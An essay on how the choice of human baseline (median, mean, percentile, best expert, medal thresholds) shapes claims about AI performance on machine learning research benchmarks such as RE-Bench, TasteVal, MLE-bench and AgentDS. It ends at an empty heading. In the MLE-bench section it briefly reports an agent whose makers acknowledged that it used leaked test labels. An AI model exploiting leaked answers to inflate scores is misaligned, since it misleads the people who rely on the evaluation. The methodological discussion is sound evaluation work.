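# Which Human Score to Compare AI With on Machine Learning Research Tasks

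## Human baselines and the scores they can yield

A human baseline is the human score, or set of scores, with which researchers compare an AI system's result. It helps readers interpret that result. If an AI system halves a program's running time, for example, that may be routine work or something few specialists could manage, and the direct way to find out is to have specialists try it.

Much of the current interest is in machine learning research, the work of designing, training and improving AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn note in *TasteVal* (2026) that developers' safety frameworks list the automation of this work among the capabilities to track, and that forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast it advances. *TasteVal* is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that measures how well an AI system chooses and interprets experiments. Claims of "super-human" performance are common,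 but Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models in *Position* and argued that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons.

### Tasks with no pass mark

In an open machine learning research task, participants try to get the best result they can within fixed limits. Typically, they get a training script and a fixed amount of computing time, and try to reach the lowest possible loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data. RE-Bench, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is a varied set of seven such tasks. In one, the participant writes a GPU program that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs, and the score is the logarithm of the time it takes. In another, the participant gets a language model with a scrambled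 embedding table (the table that turns words into numbers) and tries to recover as much of its lost performance as possible. In a third, the participant builds a chatbot from GPT-2, a small and old model, and the score is how often another model picks its answers over those of two rivals.

None of these has a definite finishing point. Unlike a bug fix, which either passes its tests or fails them, a correct GPU program can nearly always be made a little faster. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, therefore adopts "no pass mark" as a design principle and scores every task on a continuous measure such as speed, cost or error. Jaffe and Sherburn also required that the best achievable score be far beyond what experts reach. On most of their tasks the only limit is theoretical, such as the lowest loss any model could reach on the given data.

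Researchers who want a pass rate anyway have to choose the threshold themselves. Kwa and colleagues needed to count every AI run as a success or a failure because they were estimating the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. On RE-Bench, they told people to get the highest score they could in eight hours, then set the threshold at the mean score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. A threshold at the median or the best human score would have given the same AI runs a different pass rate.

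Numeric scores also cover only part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had AI agents work on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, then had the original authors review the resulting papers. Such a review can't be plotted on the same axis as a loss. Kwa and colleagues concede that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to leave less room for value judgements. The comparisons below cover work that a program can score.

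### Putting scores on one scale

Seconds, losses and win rates do not average. Researchers therefore rescale each task so that a weak starting solution gets 0 and a chosen reference solution gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw result, $s_{\text{start}}$ the raw result of the starting solution and $s_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference. Suppose the starting script reaches a loss of 4.0 and the reference solution 3.5. Somebody who gets the loss down to 3.7 has covered 0.3 of the 0.5 between them and scores 0.6. The formula works whether high or low raw numbers are good, and nothing in it stops a result from landing above 1 or below 0. (Benchmark papers often call the starting solution a "baseline" too. That is a different thing from a human baseline.)

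The meaning of a normalised score then depends on which result is set to 1. Some benchmarks use a person's result. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks from seven competitions at machine learning conferences and sets the top human entry to 100%. Jaffe and Sherburn set the best expert attempt to 1. Other reference scores are less closely tied to human performance. AIRS-Bench, as described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), sets the best published result to 1 and the worst score from any AI agent to 0. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) normalises scores using "human best" values, some of which are winning scores from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, while others are the best known results for a benchmark. One of these values is 3.000 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a textbook game, and its listed source is the task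 specification.

In OWE-Bench, the top of the scale need not involve people. Six of its 26 ceilings are exact answers, six are estimated engineering bounds, four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or reference solution and two are targets that the task writers set. The leading AI system averaged 54.6% on this scale, but Cole and colleagues warn that the scores "are not percentages of human capability", so this does not mean the system is about half as good as an engineer. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) has no upper reference and reports the percentage improvement over a published result. On that measure, raising accuracy from 50% to 55% counts as a 10% improvement and raising it from 90% to 95% as 5.6%, although the second change halves the errors.

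Atari games are an early example of how much the choice of human reference matters. For years researchers scored game-playing programs on a scale with a random player at 0% and one standard human baseline at 100%. Rainbow, a leading learning algorithm of the time, had a median score of about 200% across the games, well above the human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected the human world records for 58 of the games, which had a median of about 4,400% on the same scale. With the records at 100% instead, Rainbow's originally reported scores had a median of 4.2%.

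Two smaller choices also affect scores. The first is whether to use a logarithmic scale. AIRS-Bench takes the logarithm of the distance from a perfect score before rescaling, so that progress close to perfection counts for more. If the worst agent had an accuracy of 50%, the best published result 99% and a new agent 95%, the plain formula would give the new agent 0.92 and the logarithmic version would give it 0.59. The second choice is how to treat negative scores. MLRC-Bench keeps them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −5.2% there despite having the best or joint best result on four of the seven tasks, because it scored −94.7% on one of the others. If MLRC-Bench had counted every negative score as 0, as OWE-Bench does, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have averaged 9.0% and the top-ranked system 9.5%.

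### Baseliners, attempts and budgets

A baseliner is a person whom researchers recruit to attempt a task so they can compare the person's results with an AI's. Kwa and colleagues' baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. These people had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A Kaggle winner is not a baseliner, because nobody recruited the winner for the comparison or matched the working conditions to the AI's.

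An attempt is one try at a task, by one person or in one AI run, under a fixed budget. Researchers choose what the budget limits. RE-Bench gave each person eight hours per attempt. TasteVal gave people and AI systems the same limits for each attempt, 40 hours of use of one H100 (a high-end AI chip) and 120 hours of elapsed time. Spending can differ even when the limits are the same. In TasteVal, the best AI system cost \$282 per attempt on average, while an expert's attempt cost \$9,123 including salary.

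The rules on tools should be stated along with the budget, because human participants now rarely work unaided. People attempting RE-Bench could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build other AI agents, gave its human participants a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant. Jaffe and Sherburn banned AI help in designing experiments and interpreting results, but had the same AI system write the code for everyone.

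The reference population is the group of people whose scores a median or percentile describes. "Better than the median" means little unless the reader knows who is in that group. Kwa and colleagues provide an example from ordinary software work. They timed the maintainers of their own code and outside contractors from their pool of baseliners on five real issues from that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An AI system that needed half an hour for it would take six times as long as the maintainer but less than half as long as the contractor, though both are skilled professionals.

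### From a set of scores to one number

When ten people attempt a task, researchers usually reduce the ten scores to one for the headline result. Kwa and colleagues took the mean, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt. *AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task and compares each attempt separately with the mean of three successful AI builds. Averaging the two people's scores would have hidden that the AI system trailed the stronger person on most tasks and did no better than either person on three.

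An invented example shows how far the summaries can drift apart. Ten experts attempt the loss-lowering task described above, under the same budget, with the starting script at 0 and the task writer's own solution at 1. Their normalised scores are:

0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.8

Six runs of an AI system under that budget score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.6.

| Human score | Value | The AI mean of 0.6 in comparison |
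|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten experts | 0.35 | 1.7 times as high |
| Mean of the ten experts | 0.5 | 1.2 times as high |
| Rank among the ten experts | – | above seven, below three |
| Best expert | 1.8 | one third as high |

The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth scores, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is higher because one person accounts for 1.8 of the 5.0 total; the mean of the other nine scores is 0.36.

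Four headlines can all be true of the same sixteen numbers: AI outperforms the typical expert, AI scores 20% above the expert average, AI beats 70% of experts, and AI achieves a third of what the best human can do. A reader who saw only the first would judge AI very differently from one who saw only the last.

The number of AI runs that pass also depends on which human score is used as the pass mark. If the pass mark is the expert mean, as on RE-Bench, four of the six AI runs pass. Five pass if it is the expert median, and none pass if it is the best expert's score.

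The four headlines are not equally robust, because the ratios depend on the starting script, whose score is set to zero. If the task writer had supplied a better script, one that would score 0.2 on the present scale, the AI mean would fall from a third of the best expert's score to a quarter, but rise from 1.7 to 2.7 times the median expert's. A rank carries less information than a ratio, but it doesn't depend on the starting script, so the AI mean would still be higher than the scores of seven of the ten experts.

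The AI's scores need a summary as well. Comparing the AI's best run with the median expert (1.0 against 0.35) would favor the AI, and comparing its mean with the best expert would favor the humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to disclose such mismatches by briefly justifying any human summary that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. It also asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Using the same measure for both sides narrows the options but doesn't settle the matter, because in the example the AI leads on means (0.6 against 0.5) and medians (0.6 against 0.35) but trails on best scores (1.0 against 1.8).

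Anyone who publishes one of these comparisons has therefore made several choices, whether or not they state them. The most visible is whether to summarize the human scores with a median, a percentile, a mean or the best of several attempts, which tends to rise with the number of attempts. Another is how many people to include. If only two of these ten experts had taken part, they could have been the two who scored 0 or the two who scored 1.0 and 1.8. A third is which attempts to count, and leaving out the two zeros would be enough to lift the human mean above the AI's. The last is which claim to make. Whether an AI system could do the work of a typical researcher and whether it could outdo the best one are separate questions, and in this example they have opposite answers.

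## How widely experts differ on open research tasks

The choice of human score matters more when experts' scores are further apart. The four headlines in the example of ten experts conflicted because the best expert scored five times as high as the median one. If all ten scores had fallen between 0.4 and 0.6, the median, mean and best scores would have been nearly the same, and the choice would hardly have mattered.

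### Bell curves and heavy tails

Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, in which most values are close to the average and extreme ones quickly become rare. About 1 value in 44 is more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, 1 in 740 is more than three above, and 1 in 32,000 is more than four above.

In a heavy-tailed distribution the drop is much slower, so a few very high values lie far above the typical one and carry much of the total. Formally, as *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) defines it, the chance of exceeding $x$ has to shrink more slowly than any exponential:

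$$\Pr(X > x)\, e^{sx} \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } s > 0$$

This condition is about arbitrarily large values, so no sample of twenty experts can confirm it, and a score with a ceiling can't satisfy it. The looser description is the useful one for human baselines.

The easiest heavy-tailed distribution to work with is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The 90th percentile of a standard bell curve is 1.28 and the 99th is 2.33. If experts' scores follow a lognormal with a median of 1 and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, a 90th-percentile expert scores $e^{1.28}$, or 3.6, and a 99th-percentile expert scores $e^{2.33}$, or 10.2. The mean is $e^{1/2}$, or 1.65, and 69% of experts score below it. Weighting each expert by their score shifts the bell curve of logarithms up by 1, so the top tenth's share of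 the total equals the chance that a value from the shifted curve exceeds 1.28, which is about 39%.

Here is the same calculation for a bell curve and for a narrower lognormal, all with a median of 1:

| Distribution of scores | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Share of the top tenth | People above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 19% | 1 in a billion |
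| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 22% | 1 in 360 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 1.65 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 39% | 1 in 12 |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart in the middle and differ mainly at the very top, where a small study has almost no data.

### Evidence from machine learning

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the least time, is a long public record of people working on an open machine learning task. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight H100 chips, and has to reach the same loss. Anyone can submit a training program that beats the current record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. The top ten would account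 for 26% if everyone had contributed equally, about 43% under the bell curve in the table, and about 64% under the wider lognormal. The speedup is therefore more concentrated than it would be under either distribution.

The 90% isn't a measure of skill, though, because contributors chose how many hours to put in and when to join, and joining early helped. METR's April 2026 analysis of the first 77 records found that techniques contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas that originated in the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. Record 12 brought a 30% speedup, essentially by switching to a newly released library. From about record 19 onwards, no single contribution was worth more than 8%. A latecomer with a clever idea could therefore account for less of the total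 than an early contestant with a routine one. The list of contributors also omits people who tried but never broke the record, and including them would make the distribution even more unequal.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested their 24 experts under the same conditions and still report "a large variance in human performance". Their evidence is a plot of normalised score against the computing time an attempt has used, pooled across all eight TasteVal tasks. A line shows the median human attempt, a shaded band covers the 30th to 70th percentiles, and a black line shows the best human attempt per task. The plot also includes median lines and bands for three AI models.

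This plot is good for seeing whether the typical expert is close to the best one, but poor for judging the tail. The band covers the middle 40% of attempts and leaves out about seven of the 24 at each end. Such a band would run from 0.59 to 1.69 for the wider lognormal in the table and from 0.74 to 1.26 for the bell curve, and with 24 attempts it would be hard to tell the two apart. The normalisation also hides how far ahead the top experts are. It always sets the best attempt on a task to 1, so an expert who finishes far ahead lowers the others' scores instead of getting a higher one.

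### Unequal output in science and programming

Studies of other kinds of work cover many more people. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some individuals publish at least fifty times as fast as others. According to *Economic returns of research*, he analyzed the output of 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found a lognormal distribution. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical case from this work in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. The ratio of fifty has to exclude those people, because a ratio to zero is undefined.

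Shockley also had an explanation, which Montroll and Shlesinger (1982) put into general form in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*. If a task succeeds only when many independent subtasks all succeed, people's success at the whole task follows a lognormal distribution, because the chances multiply. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes 35% of projects, about three times the 11% finished by someone who gets each step right 80% of the time. Machine learning research plausibly works like this, because a good result needs a sound idea, a correct implementation, sensible settings and a correct reading of the outcome. If so, we should expect a skewed distribution even among people who differ little at any single step.

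Later samples are much bigger. A study by Kwiek of 17,211 European researchers, cited in *Lotka and the distribution of scientific productivity*, found that the most productive tenth wrote about half of all publications. A lognormal gives that share when its log standard deviation is about 1.3, somewhat wider than in the last row of the table. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that individual performance in general follows a power law, which has a heavier tail than the lognormal. Under a power law, each doubling of the score cuts the number of people above it by the same factor. They tested this on 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of 54 fields over nine and a half years, and the power law fitted better than the bell curve in every field.

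That result is less decisive than it sounds. The test compared only two candidate distributions, and a bell curve is a poor match for a count that is low for most people. Montroll and Shlesinger had already shown that a wide lognormal can look like a power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley later sorted distributions of output into four categories (power law, lognormal, exponential tail and roughly symmetric) and linked each to a different generating process. The sample of researchers also includes only authors with at least one article in a top journal, so it provides no information about the lower end.

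Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, believe that the extreme skew may have come from what O'Boyle and Aguinis chose to count, and that job performance could still be close to a bell curve. They list seven requirements for a valid measure, including that it reflects behavior and that it combines many behaviors. Adding up many separate pieces of work does tend to make a distribution more like a bell curve. But a score on an open research task fails both requirements, because it records the outcome of a single piece of work. Even if Beck and colleagues are right about jobs, their argument gives little reason to expect a bell curve in a human baseline.

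Experiments on programmers are closer to a human baseline, because everyone in a group attempts the same task. The most famous number from this field is 28 to 1, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest working time among twelve professionals whom Grant and Sackman tested in 1966. This ratio is misleading because the two programmers worked under different conditions. According to Communications of the ACM, the slowest took 170 hours working in machine language and submitting jobs in batches, while the fastest took 6 hours in a high-level language on a time-shared computer. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) compares programmers who worked under the same conditions and finds a largest ratio of 14 to 1, or 9.5 to 1 without the three people who chose a low-level language. Construx's *Origins of 10X*, which defends the popular claim of tenfold differences between programmers,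 accepts that the study had flaws but maintains that large differences remain after allowing for them, and Prechelt's figures support this.

Prechelt also objected that the ratio of best to worst grows with the number of people taking part. Under the narrower lognormal in the table, the typical ratio is between 3 and 4 in a group of six and about 12 in a group of a hundred, even though the spread is the same. He preferred to split each group into a faster and a slower half and compare their medians. In a collection of 1,491 working times from 614 people, the slower half's median was typically about twice the faster half's. Comparing the slowest quarter with the fastest gave a ratio of 2 or 3 to 1. Writing new programs produced larger gaps than maintaining or understanding existing ones. A ratio of 2 between the halves corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.5, the middle row of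 the table, so programmers' times vary about half as much on the log scale as in the wide lognormal.

These data can tell us only a limited amount about research tasks. Most kinds of task had a long right tail of working times, but the people in that tail are the slow ones, since there is no upper limit on how long someone can take. In the data on Java programming in *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), the slowest person took 17 times as long as the fastest, the 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the median. Because these are working times, the 3.7 compares a slow programmer with a typical one and does not measure how far ahead the fast ones are. *Vignettes* nevertheless concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average.

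The second limitation is that in most of Prechelt's experiments some participants saved time by delivering worse work, so participants with similar times may have produced work of different quality. On an open machine learning task, everyone gets the same amount of time and the quality of the work varies. I expect quality on these tasks to vary more than completion time did in the programming studies, but those studies can't show whether it does.

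### Skill and luck

An expert who scores 3.6 on a task where the median is 1 may be much better than the others, or may have happened to try a good idea first. This kind of luck can make a large difference. The two NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one tinkered for about 20 hours before any record seemed within reach. One contributor's first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the code and the submission process. That was about 420 times as long as his last, which took about 10 minutes, though he called the quick one unrepresentative. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) likewise mentions a small study by Curtis in which the same developer's times for fixing defects varied a lot from task to task. Measurement noise adds further variation. When METR ran AI models on the speedrun, two of them appeared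 to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their final programs again.

Chance alone can produce a heavy tail. *Talent vs Luck* (2018) simulates careers in which talent follows a bell curve and random events raise or lower each person's success. Final success followed a power law. The most successful person in each run had a talent of 0.667 on average, against 0.6 for the whole population, and people with talent above 0.8 came first in only 3% of runs. A simulation can't establish how much luck matters in real careers, but it shows that people with fairly equal talent can end up with very unequal success. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal review by a careers charity, therefore concentrates on how much people differ predictably, and warns that the importance of these differences is often oversold.

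For a single task, the split can be written as

$$\log(\text{score}) = \text{average for the task} + \text{skill} + \text{luck}$$

where skill stays with a person from one attempt to the next and luck is drawn afresh each time. If the two are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. A study with one attempt per person observes only the sum. TasteVal has 24 human attempts from 24 experts, and the same 24 scores could come from people of very different ability or from equally able people with different luck.

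Having each expert attempt the task a second time would help show how much of the spread comes from skill and how much from luck. Under the wide lognormal, the expert who scored 3.6 would score 3.6 again if the spread were all skill. If it were all luck, the second score would be a new draw with a median of 1. If skill and luck contributed equal variance, the median second score would be 1.9. Across the group, the correlation between first and second log scores equals the share of the variance that comes from skill. With 24 people and a true share of one half, the estimate of that share would still be rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.75.

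People learn from their first attempt at a task, so a second attempt isn't a fair repeat. Giving each person several different tasks avoids this, but then someone who is good at GPU programming and bad at choosing data will look inconsistent rather than specialized. The cleanest design would have several people each attempt several tasks of each type, but that requires a lot of expert time when one attempt takes days.

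AI systems don't have this problem, since every run can start without any memory of the last. TasteVal runs each model six times on each task. The human and AI bands in its plot measure different things, because a model's runs within a task differ only by luck, while the human attempts also come from different people.

### The tail depends on the scale

How unequal a set of scores looks also depends on the units. Suppose five experts try to lower the loss of a training script, and suppose the original script would need twice the computing power for every further 0.05 of loss. Each reduction in loss then translates into a speedup, the factor by which the expert's version saves computing power:

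| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Speedup | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 8 | 18.8 |

Both rows describe the same five results in the same order. The best expert achieves twice the median and 38% of the total in the first row, and eight times the median and 68% of the total in the second.

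An AI system that lowers the loss by 0.18, a speedup of about 12, would beat three of the five experts in either row. Its loss reduction would be 12.5% above the human mean, but its speedup would be about a third below. A study that compared means could therefore report a win or a defeat from the same results, depending on the unit.

The same conversion can create a heavy tail. If the experts' reductions in loss followed a normal distribution, their speedups would follow a lognormal one, because each speedup is 2 raised to a multiple of the reduction. Taking logarithms shrinks such a tail, so the log scale of RE-Bench's GPU task makes an exceptionally fast program look less exceptional. In TasteVal, the leading model is 2.30 times as good as the expert baseline when measured by compute and 1.14 times as good by final score, although the two measures differ in more than their units.

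The NanoGPT figures also depend on the unit used to measure progress. The two contributors METR interviewed hold 30% of the records but account for 12% of the speedup. The contestants who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 22.5 made over half of all the progress up to April 2026 if it is measured in minutes, but about a fifth if it is measured in halvings, because the time halved about five times.

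## Comparing with the median expert or a percentile

"AI beats the median expert" and "AI reaches the 90th percentile" both describe where an AI system's score falls among people's scores. Let $F(s)$ be the share of the reference population that scores below $s$. An AI system with score $s$ beats the median expert if $F(s)$ is at least 0.5, and reaches the 90th percentile if $F(s)$ is at least 0.9. Neither claim includes the size of the lead, so both remain true if the scores are converted to different units.

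$F$ has no value until somebody specifies whose scores it describes. Take the AI mean of 0.6 from the example of ten experts, and suppose the researchers had recruited differently:

| Reference population | Median | Share scoring below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five best of the ten experts | 0.7 | 40% |
| All ten experts | 0.35 | 70% |
| The ten experts and thirty beginners who all score below 0.2 | below 0.2 | 92.5% |

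The same AI result is below the median in the first row and above the 90th percentile in the last. A reader who knows only the percentile can't tell which of these situations produced it.

Published percentile formulas also differ slightly. For a system that comes third in a field of ten, *AgentGA* (2026) would report 70%, *AIRA_2* (2026) 78%, and *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) 0.8. In a field of 1,000, the three formulas agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice of formula matters only for small groups.

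### Entering an AI system in old Kaggle competitions

The main example of this kind of comparison is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. The agent gets a competition's description and data, has up to 24 hours to train models, and submits a file of predictions. A script grades the file on the competition's metric, and a saved copy of the human leaderboard shows where that score would have placed. Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard during a competition and a private one, on held-back data, for the final ranking. *MLE-bench* uses the private one because people sometimes tune their entries to the public one.

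The AI system and the humans aren't always scored on the same test data. Kaggle often keeps its test sets secret, so for many competitions Chan and colleagues had to set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. They checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions got similar scores on the old and new versions. However, *KompeteAI* (2025) reports submitting the output of several agents to Kaggle itself for the 22 easiest competitions, where all comparable systems won medals less often than on MLE-bench. Each system ran only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to take seriously the warning in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) that reaching a medal threshold on the benchmark is not the same as winning a medal in a live competition.

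The headline result on MLE-bench is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal. Chan and colleagues apply Kaggle's own cut-offs, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
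| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

The percentile needed for a medal therefore depends on how many teams enter the competition. A bronze requires beating 60% of the field when there are 200 teams, 80% when there are 500 and 90% when there are 1,000. This scaling is meant to make a medal reflect a similar achievement in every competition, but it does so only if large competitions attract proportionately more weak entrants.

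The variation is even greater for gold. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 306 submissions that variants of one agent made to 17 of the competitions. Of the 31 golds, 17 came from one competition, on detecting insults in online comments, which had only 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold. In the largest competition, which had 4,539 teams, gold required 19th place or better, roughly the top 0.4%, and none of the submissions earned it.

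### Who is on the leaderboard

Each row of a Kaggle leaderboard is a team, so the "median human" on MLE-bench is a median team. *AgentGA* describes these leaderboards as a mix of serious competitors, casual entries and combined solutions made with help from automated tools, in proportions that vary between competitions. A team that uploads one quick attempt counts as much towards the median as one that worked for three months.

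In other respects, the comparison puts the AI system at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues point out that human contestants often have weeks or months, while an agent in their main experiment gets a day. But an agent can use models and techniques that appeared only after a competition closed, so beating the median team of an old competition should be easier today than it was then.

A comparison with one group of people is easily mistaken for a comparison with another. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent won more medals on MLE-bench than the systems it was compared with, and says this suggests the agent can "exceed the capabilities of the majority of human machine learning researchers" on some complex tasks. But the medals are based on leaderboards that rank whoever entered, so they don't show how many entrants were machine learning researchers or how those researchers placed.

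Some leaderboards are also so crowded that the median is close to the top. *MLZero* (2025) lists the score that each medal requires. In a competition on classifying toxic comments, the median entry scored 0.981 and gold required 0.987. In one on identifying dog breeds, the median entry had an error of 0.47 and gold required 0.0005. A score just above the median is therefore close to gold in the first competition but far from it in the second. Ko and colleagues found that 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0 in a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, so a submission with 0.99996 beat 87.7% of the field but won no medal.

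### One system, three verdicts

In 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a framework called AIDE, beat the median in 29.4% of attempts and won a medal in 16.9%. It averaged seven gold medals across the 75 competitions, though Kaggle asks for only five to make someone a Grandmaster, its highest rank. The same system was thus below the median team most of the time and, by its count of golds, past one of the requirements for the site's elite. (Chan and colleagues caution that some of these competitions never awarded medals and that the agent had newer technology than the entrants.)

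Those numbers are now history. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, report on an agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and searches through many candidate programs, with 12 hours per competition. Their results are averages over three runs:

| Human score on each leaderboard | Share of competitions | Out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median team | 76.0% | 57 |
| Any medal | 65.3% | 49 |
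| Gold medal | 34.7% | 26 |

MLEvolve's results can look strong or weak depending on the human score chosen for comparison. It outperforms the median competitor in three out of four competitions but misses gold in nearly two out of three. The rows also show that it failed to beat the median in 18 competitions, beat the median without winning a medal in eight, and won bronze or silver in 23.

The 76.0% is the share of competitions in which MLEvolve beat the median human competitor, not the share of people it beat. A narrow win over the median counts the same as first place. Du and colleagues call the average share of human competitors beaten the "beat ratio", and it was 88.4% on the 22 easiest competitions. The 76.0% also doesn't compare MLEvolve with any one group of people, because each competition had its own field. Hardly anybody enters 75 competitions, and when Chan and colleagues checked,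 only nine people had ever won medals in that many.

The ranking of agents can depend on the cut-off. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 competitions, eight more than MLEvolve, but only 19 golds to MLEvolve's 26. The conditions differed, since Pro² Agent had 48 hours per competition and its result comes from a single run. But the comparison table in *MLEvolve* shows a similar contrast between two earlier agents that each had 24 hours. MARS and ML-Master 2.0 won medals in nearly the same share of competitions (56.0% and 56.4%), but their gold rates were 31.1% and 19.6%.

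The public ranking on OpenAI's *mle bench* page lists a higher medal rate, 77.8%, for a system called Disarray. OpenAI marks that entry because its makers acknowledged that the agent used leaked test labels. Leaks may also have affected human scores. In a competition on predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed, one data field reveals the answer, and OpenAI says the competition should be dropped. *MLZero* lists its gold threshold as 0.979 and its silver threshold as 0.765, a gap that would make sense if a few human teams had found the leak.

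Several recent papers prefer the average percentile to medal counts. *AIRA_2* argues that a percentile uses the whole range of performance, whereas a medal rate can jump when a score moves slightly across a threshold. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) found that its smaller models won medals in only one or two competitions, so their medal count stayed flat even when they improved in other competitions. The two measures can also rank agents differently. In data from Ko and colleagues, the plain version of the agent won gold in 11.8% of attempts and a modified version in 5.9%, but the modified version had the higher average percentile, 47.2 against 36.9.

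Percentiles can make small differences in score look large on crowded leaderboards. In a competition on converting written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 was at the 6th percentile and 0.990 was at the 47th.

### A median of 0.156

AgentDS shows how much a median can depend on the rules for taking part. Luo and colleagues ran a ten-day competition in October 2025 with 17 data science challenges from six industries, such as predicting hospital readmissions or pricing insurance. They built the data so that standard methods would do poorly without knowledge of the industry. More than 400 people or teams registered, and 29 teams, with 80 members in total, submitted solutions. Teams could use any AI tools, so the median describes people with AI help.

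On each challenge, a team that ranks $r$ among the $n$ teams that submitted gets

$$q = \frac{n + 1 - r}{n}$$

which is 1 for first place and $1/n$ for last. A team that didn't submit gets 0. The overall score averages a team's results within each industry and then across the six industries.

The median team scored 0.156 and the best team 0.860. Luo and colleagues later ran AI systems without human help and placed their results among the teams':

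| AI system working alone | Overall score | Rank among the 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| MorphMind, a data analysis tool | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5, prompted once per challenge | 0.415 | 11th |
| Julius AI, a data analysis tool | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o, prompted once per challenge | 0.183 | 14th |

Every AI system in the table beat the median, including GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. None came close to the top teams. Luo and colleagues emphasize this gap and conclude that human expertise remains essential.

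The first result is weaker than it looks because the median is so low. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the other five industries would score 1/6, or 0.167, and finish above the median. A team in the middle of the field on all 17 challenges would score about 0.5. The median of 0.156 therefore mostly reflects how many challenges teams skipped. If Luo and colleagues had counted everyone who registered, the median would have been zero. Claude Code scored 0.458, almost three times the median, but on an average challenge it placed slightly below the middle of the teams that had submitted something.

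The three tools that could run and revise their code, MorphMind, Claude Code and Julius AI, had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days for the whole competition. The results are therefore good evidence that a quick automated attempt doesn't match the best teams, but they provide little evidence of how well the same tools could do with more time.

### The top competitor as the yardstick

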